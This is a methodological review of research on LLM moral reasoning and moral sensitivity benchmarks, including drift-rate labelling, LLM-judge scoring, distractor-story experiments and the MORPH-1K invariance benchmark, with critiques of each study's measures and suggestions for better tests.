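Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, label each step separately. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B 1,200 scenarios from ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, a set of narratives with one moral and one immoral action. Each model had to reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. GPT-oss-120b then divided 100 points for each step among five theories:

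- act utilitarianism, which looks for the best overall consequences
- Kantian deontology, which is about duties
- virtue ethics, which is about character
- contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject
- contractarianism, which asks what rules self-interested people would agree to.

The theory with the most points became the label for the step. The main measure was the drift rate:

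drift rate = number of times the label changes / 3

A sequence of duty, duty, consequences, consequences has a drift rate of 1/3. The label changed 55–58% of the time on average, and only 16–18% of the sequences kept the same label throughout.

Those figures probably overstate how much the reasoning shifts. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points. If one step gets 30 points for duty and 29 for consequences, and the next gets 29 and 30, the label changes even though the reasoning is almost the same. The scorer also had to distribute all 100 points, so even a step with no moral reasoning would get a label.

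A change of label isn't necessarily a fault either. Someone deciding about the piano can sensibly consider both gratitude and who would benefit most. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy was 60.8% when models reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory, but 53.4% when they had to use only one.

### How people checked the labels

Three trained annotators checked samples of the labels. When they divided the points themselves, the mean cosine between their divisions and the scorer's was 0.859. This is weak evidence that people and the scorer recognised the same theories, because a cosine between two sets of positive numbers is rarely low. For example, if the scorer gave a step 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, an annotator who gave every theory 20 points without reading the step would get a cosine of 0.89.

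The annotators also endorsed 94.4% of the changes between theories as logically justified. The scorer's ratings averaged only about 0.19 out of 1. The 16–18% of sequences without any change had automatically received a 1, so the rest must have averaged less than 0.03. Either the scorer or the annotators were badly wrong about these changes, or the two used different definitions of "justified".

The annotators also rated the coherence of whole sequences, and their average ratings for three categories were almost identical, at 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 out of 100. A consistency measure that Huang, Kwak and An built from the labels correlated at 0.96 with the scorer's own coherence ratings, but they point out that this is not independent validation. The scorer had received the labels, along with instructions to give higher ratings to sequences that kept to one theory.

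Huang, Kwak and An also looked for the labels inside Llama and Qwen. Each layer of these models produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of every step and trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the division of points from them. The probe predicted best from the 63rd of 81 layers in Llama and the 17th of 81 in Qwen. Its error, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted division matches the actual one, was 17–22% lower than that of a prediction based only on the position of the step.

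The probes show that the activations contain some information about the labels, but not that the models reached their judgements because of duties or consequences. After a model writes about a duty, its activations would probably reflect the word whether or not the duty influenced its answer. Changing the activations during generation is a better test of cause, but it gave mixed results. The accuracy advantage of consistent sequences grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen but fell from 1.3 points to slightly below zero in Llama.

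### Whether ethical vocabulary earns credit

A sceptic could argue that all these methods reward answers for sounding like moral philosophy. A step that mentions "duty" is easy to label as deontology, and a judge may be more likely to find moral considerations in an answer that names them in familiar terms.

Huang, Kwak and An found that sequences of step labels for the virtue items from ETHICS most often ended with the virtue ethics label. They take this as a sign that the labels respond to the content of a scenario. But those items name character traits, so a simple word count might produce the same pattern.

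Their pilot study also suggests that ethical-sounding text can get high ratings from a judge model even when the final answer is wrong. GPT-4o-mini rated how moral each reasoning step was, and all six models averaged above 80 out of 100. The models' answers matched the expected ones 67–84% of the time on ETHICS but only about 31% of the time on Social Chemistry 101. The low accuracy on the latter is partly due to its five-point scale, and the judge was rating morality, not the quality of the argument.

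MoReBench is better protected against giving credit for merely naming moral theories, because its criteria cover particular points. In one dilemma, an AI tutor at a chess academy must decide whether to give students fewer hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace mentioned deontology and utilitarianism but failed a criterion about students playing worse in tournaments if their thinking didn't develop. GPT-5 mini's trace passed. It mentioned that coaches worried about critical thinking and that a championship was near, but never stated outright that the students would play worse. Naming the theories didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro here, but the judge seems to have supplied a step missing from GPT-5 mini's argument.

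Zhu and Lazar's matched criteria are stronger evidence that wording affects scores, since similar points had different pass rates. But Zhu and Lazar varied the wording of the criteria, and the objection is about the wording of the answers. A direct test would score several versions of the same answer. One could keep the plain argument for giving Leo the piano, and another could make the same argument in terms of gratitude and fair distribution. A third could use moral vocabulary without the argument, such as "Justice and the dignity of every stakeholder require a principled allocation." A judge that recognises moral reasoning should give the first two about the same score and the third a much lower one.

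## Scenarios whose moral features are not marked

A dilemma in MoReBench usually contains the considerations a good answer should mention and little else. Critics argue that testing a model on such a plainly moral scenario does part of the model's work for it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) calls the moral features of these scenarios "pre-highlighted". The writer keeps the facts that obviously matter and leaves out distractions such as the weather. Readers expect writers to mention things for a reason, so whatever remains also looks relevant. Verbs like "steal" and "lie" signal what is at stake, and a closing question presents the situation as a dilemma.

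The question "Should Dan lie to his landlord about his dog?" is an invented example of a marked scenario. In an unmarked version, Dan asks a chatbot to fill in a rental form. He gives his income, his moving date and the name of his dog's vet, then asks it to enter "none" under pets. A model can recognise the lie only by connecting the dog's vet with the answer "none", which Dan doesn't do himself.

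Selecting scenarios by vocabulary, topic or annotator agreement favours versions that highlight their moral features. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to replace curated scenarios with unfiltered streams of information. Three recent studies moved in that direction by adding irrelevant material to moral scenarios, but reached different conclusions about how well models perform under these conditions.

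### Published vignettes and new ones

In the first of two experiments, Kilov and colleagues used 12 published vignettes, three each from DailyDilemmas, Moral Stories and two other sources. In one, a reviewer must choose between publicly criticising a harmful product and staying silent to keep on good terms with its maker. Six language models and 22 people recruited online listed up to five morally relevant features of a vignette, weighted them and gave reasons for them. They also recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers.

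For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from 30 narratives in an unpublished collection and add irrelevant details. An expert in moral philosophy then chose the best 12 results. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The text mentions recent rain, a train and barking dogs, but also three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. It never uses the word "neglect". Ethan tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else.

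The same six models answered, along with another 22 laypeople and 12 professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers. Kilov and colleagues converted the comparisons into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which sets the lay answers at zero. If a system's score is β, then

probability that a rater prefers its answer to the lay answer = e^β / (1 + e^β)

The table shows the scores for identifying morally relevant features. "Similar" means no significant difference from the lay answers.

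| System | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | Similar |
| o1 | +0.24 | Similar |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | Similar | Similar |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Similar | −0.21 |
| Philosophers | Not included | Similar |

Raters would prefer Claude's list to the lay one about 53% of the time for the published vignettes, but 41% for the new ones. Claude and Gemini also did worse than laypeople at weighting features in the second experiment. No system differed significantly from laypeople at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the decline was mostly in identifying and weighting features.

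MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a report from the group that ran the study, overstates how well the two experiments can separate possible causes when it describes them as something like a natural experiment on the field's assumptions. The new vignettes differed from the published ones in that they included irrelevant details, used less moral language and had not been published before. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the published vignettes in training, so some of the decline could be due to the new ones being unfamiliar. The lay answers were also new, and better ones would have lowered every model's score.

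The lay answers weren't typical either. For each vignette, the researchers picked the best of four to six lay responses but used each model's first response, so the models lost to selected answers rather than to the average person. This doesn't explain the change between the two experiments, because the researchers did it in both. They chose from only three philosophers' responses per vignette, which may be one reason the philosophers did no better than laypeople.

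### Emotional stories before a scenario

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, left the scenarios unchanged and put an unrelated story before each one. They drew on psychological research in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Their 30 stories (ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative) came from a database of short emotional texts. One describes a picnic, another brushing out a complicated hairdo, and another a drunk man who grabs "you" by the sleeve at a station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

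They tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1 on three sets of scenarios: MoralChoice, 500 everyday actions from a collection called Norm Bank, and 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole". In MoralChoice, the model had to choose between two actions by answering "A" or "B". Where one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, Shaw and colleagues calculated

moral action probability = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

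The table shows the averages for scenarios with a clearly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them.

| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

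Shaw and colleagues' headline result, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama. But neutral stories produced about two-thirds of the same decline, so most of it wasn't due to negative emotion. The stories averaged 941 characters, while a MoralChoice scenario has one short sentence of context, and the added length alone may make a small model worse at answering the question. Qwen's results are better evidence of an emotional effect because only negative stories lowered its score. GPT-4.1's score fell by only about one point, although its probability of choosing the wrong action rose roughly sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%.

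The other two sets gave similar but less consistent results. After a negative story, Qwen's average probability of calling an everyday action wrong rose from 12% to 33%. Gemma's probability of blaming everyone in a forum post rose from 0% to 7%. GPT-4.1 again changed little.

A model can change its answer without having missed what matters. The prompt contained a story about "you" followed by "Which of the following would you do?", which a model could read as a question about how a person would behave after a bad experience. In its reasoning, Qwen sometimes treated the story as a clue to the user's mood. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen reason before answering, the drop from negative stories shrank from 7.4 to 1.2 points on a sample of 50 scenarios. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context helped Qwen but not Llama.

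Shaw and colleagues also ran a classifier for moral foundations on the models' explanations of their verdicts on the forum posts. Average scores typically changed by less than 2%, and the changes were generally not significant, even where verdicts shifted. The explanations apparently still contained the same broad kinds of concern. But a classifier with only five categories could easily miss a smaller change, such as a shift in sympathy from one person in the dispute to another.

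### How MORPH-1K selects its cases

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion than the earlier *Discerning What Matters*. Four of the earlier paper's five authors worked on both. The later paper introduces MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 vignettes with noisy versions of each.

The researchers first gave Claude Opus 4.6 the eMFD, a dictionary that gives each word a probability for each moral foundation, and asked it for themes. It produced 52, with five or six each for the virtue and vice sides of every foundation, such as "Protection & Rescue" for care. They used each theme alone and paired with each theme from the other foundations, which gave 1,133 single themes and pairs. For each of these, GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette in each of four settings (interpersonal, professional, societal and involving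 outsiders), for a total of 4,532.

The researchers then scored the vignettes with the eMFD. They rejected any that had fewer listed words than unlisted ones, or whose score for the intended foundation was no higher than the average across foundations. This removed 318 vignettes, or 7%. They sorted the remaining 4,214 into 200 groups by setting and foundations and kept about five from each, prioritizing those with the highest foundation scores. Each group that combined two foundations originally had at least 25 vignettes, so this preference had a large effect on which ones were kept.

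Each vignette also appeared with five kinds of noise. Three were the positive, neutral and negative stories from Shaw and colleagues, and the fourth was an unrelated chat history from WildChat. For the fifth, GPT-5.4 added irrelevant details to the vignette itself, and the researchers accepted the result only if the ratio of listed to unlisted words fell. GPT-5.4 then added features that could matter morally in another case but were not supposed to matter in this one.

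In the sample vignette, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the same women always end up with the unpaid work. The noisy version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and Anika's job as a nurse.

### Comparing two lists of features

MORPH-1K tests invariance, meaning whether a model's answer stays the same when nothing morally relevant has changed. The argument has four steps:

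1. Earlier comparisons with people suggest that models identify the right features in clean vignettes.
2. The noise adds nothing morally relevant.
3. A model that identifies the right features should therefore list much the same ones for the clean and noisy versions.
4. If it does, there is evidence that it has identified the right features despite the noise.

Nobody has to decide which features are correct for each vignette. This avoids the cost of collecting human answers. It also avoids a problem with LLM judges, which would need moral sensitivity themselves to score it in another model.

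Kilov and colleagues asked eight models three times for the morally relevant features of each version and merged the three lists. They used an embedding model to compare the merged lists. If the noisy list has n features and c_i is the highest cosine between its feature i and any feature in the clean list, then

similarity (noisy to clean) = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) / n

They repeated the calculation from the clean list to the noisy one. Both directions are needed because the first score falls when the noisy list has a new feature, and the second falls when it is missing one.

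The floor for each model's similarity scores was the average similarity between its answers to two unrelated vignettes, calculated over 500 such pairs.

| Model | Average similarity, clean and noisy | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
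| GLM 5.1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Every model scored well above its floor with every kind of noise. Kilov and colleagues concluded that the noise left the moral content of the answers largely intact.

The floor is easy to reach, however. Suppose a model lists "the relatives need care" and "women do most of the work" for the clean Patel vignette. For the noisy version, it repeats the first feature verbatim but replaces the second with "the room is noisy". If the highest cosine for each unmatched feature is 0.6, similarity is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80 in both directions, which is as high as Nemotron's score even though the model has lost half of the relevant features.

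Real models also reword features without changing their meaning, so a score of 0.80 may involve no loss. Researchers could separate rewording from loss by comparing two independent sets of answers to the same clean vignette. If those also had a similarity of about 0.85, the noise would have made almost no difference. Kilov and colleagues calculated a floor for the similarity score but did not make this comparison, which would give the ceiling.

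Embeddings may also miss moral differences. "Anika must keep the ritual" and "Anika may abandon the ritual" would probably have a high cosine similarity because they share a subject and most of their words. Zhu and Lazar, who used embeddings to compare rubrics, warn that embeddings aren't sensitive to normative content and that two points with a high cosine similarity can still differ in detail, so they also had an LLM judge read the rubrics. MORPH-1K, which Lazar also worked on, relies on embeddings alone to avoid depending on a judge.

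The number of features did differ significantly between clean and noisy versions in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items, but they can't rule out moral changes that the similarity score was too coarse to detect. With 1,000 vignettes, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant, and they didn't report the size or direction of the changes.

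They tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a far weaker model, to check that the score could detect failure. Several of its results were around or below 0.61, the average floor of the other models. This shows that the score can detect a large failure, but not that it would detect when a capable model's list omits one important feature. A stricter check would change the facts, for instance by having the Patel men do half the caring, and measure how far the score falls.

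Kilov and colleagues describe invariance as necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, since a model that gave the same generic list every time would be perfectly invariant. The floors help detect this, because such a model would also have a floor of 1. But they can't detect a model that consistently misses the same moral feature. If it overlooks the burden on the women in both versions of the Patel vignette, its two lists can still match perfectly.

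### Moral words in MORPH-1K

Moral vocabulary influenced the clean vignettes through the themes, the rejection rule and the preference for high scores. The Patel vignette, for example, mentions "duties" and ends with the question of whether respecting family structures is "an obligation in itself" or whether "loyalty" sometimes means revising inherited roles. GPT-5.4's instructions also called for a "clear moral tension". The vignettes therefore retain most of the highlighting that *Discerning What Matters* criticised.

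The added noise doesn't remove the moral language. GPT-5.4 had to keep the existing wording when it added details, so the noisy Patel vignette still contains "duties", "obligation" and "loyalty". A model could produce similar lists for both versions by looking for those words and ignoring the clock. The researchers didn't test this, but the way they selected the vignettes suggests that MORPH-1K provides little evidence about how models handle moral features expressed without moral words. However, the eMFD lists many everyday words, so a high score doesn't guarantee overt moral language in every vignette.

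The word score is also a weak check on the added details. A sentence such as "Anika's uncles have never cooked for their parents" could lower the ratio of listed words while making the division of work look more unfair. The researchers also had two experts independently review modified vignettes, and after 30 the experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. This is much better evidence than a word count because the experts could consider what each detail meant in context.

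Even if none of the 30 vignettes the experts checked contained a morally relevant addition, up to about 10% of the full set still could. Whether Anika's job is relevant is debatable, since some people would say that a nurse has more to offer her older relatives, or more right to a rest from caring. The experts also judged only the additions, so their agreement can't show whether the original vignettes cover moral problems described in plain language.

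An invariance test could examine this by treating the moral vocabulary as the irrelevant part. A researcher could replace Anika's complaint with "Her mother and aunts did the washing and the night visits last year, and her uncles came for lunch", and remove the closing question. If a model's output still mentioned the unequal burden, that would be good evidence that the model didn't depend on the moral words.

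### Why the studies disagree

MORPH-1K, *Discerning What Matters*, and Shaw and colleagues' study measured different things, so their results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. In *Discerning What Matters*, people judged whether a model's list was better than a selected human one. A model that gave the same mediocre list for clean and noisy versions of a vignette could do badly on that comparison but well on MORPH-1K.

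Shaw and colleagues mainly measured verdicts. A model may identify the same considerations in both versions but weigh them differently after a disturbing story. This is consistent with their finding that verdicts shifted while the moral foundations in the explanations hardly changed. MORPH-1K didn't collect verdicts, so it can't show whether the noise would have changed them.

The models also came from different generations. *Discerning What Matters* tested models released in 2024 and early 2025, and three of Shaw and colleagues' four main models had only three or four billion parameters. MORPH-1K used models from February to April 2026, all set to high reasoning effort. Newer models may really be better at ignoring noise, and Qwen's improvement when it could reason suggests the settings matter too. Researchers would have to give the same models all three tasks to find out how much each factor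 contributes.

Newer results on verdicts are less encouraging. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) scores models acting as agents on four properties, including whether surface features change their verdicts. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, shifted the violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. Stable lists of moral features therefore don't guarantee stable behaviour.

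Neither *Discerning What Matters* nor MORPH-1K tested whether models notice a moral problem unprompted, because both asked for morally relevant features. Someone told to look for them in Ethan's visit will probably consider the children, but a chatbot asked only to write up his report on whether the home suits a cat might not. A test of unprompted noticing would put such details into ordinary requests and count how often the model raises them. It would also need similar requests with nothing wrong in them, since a model that raised moral concerns about every home visit would otherwise get a perfect score.
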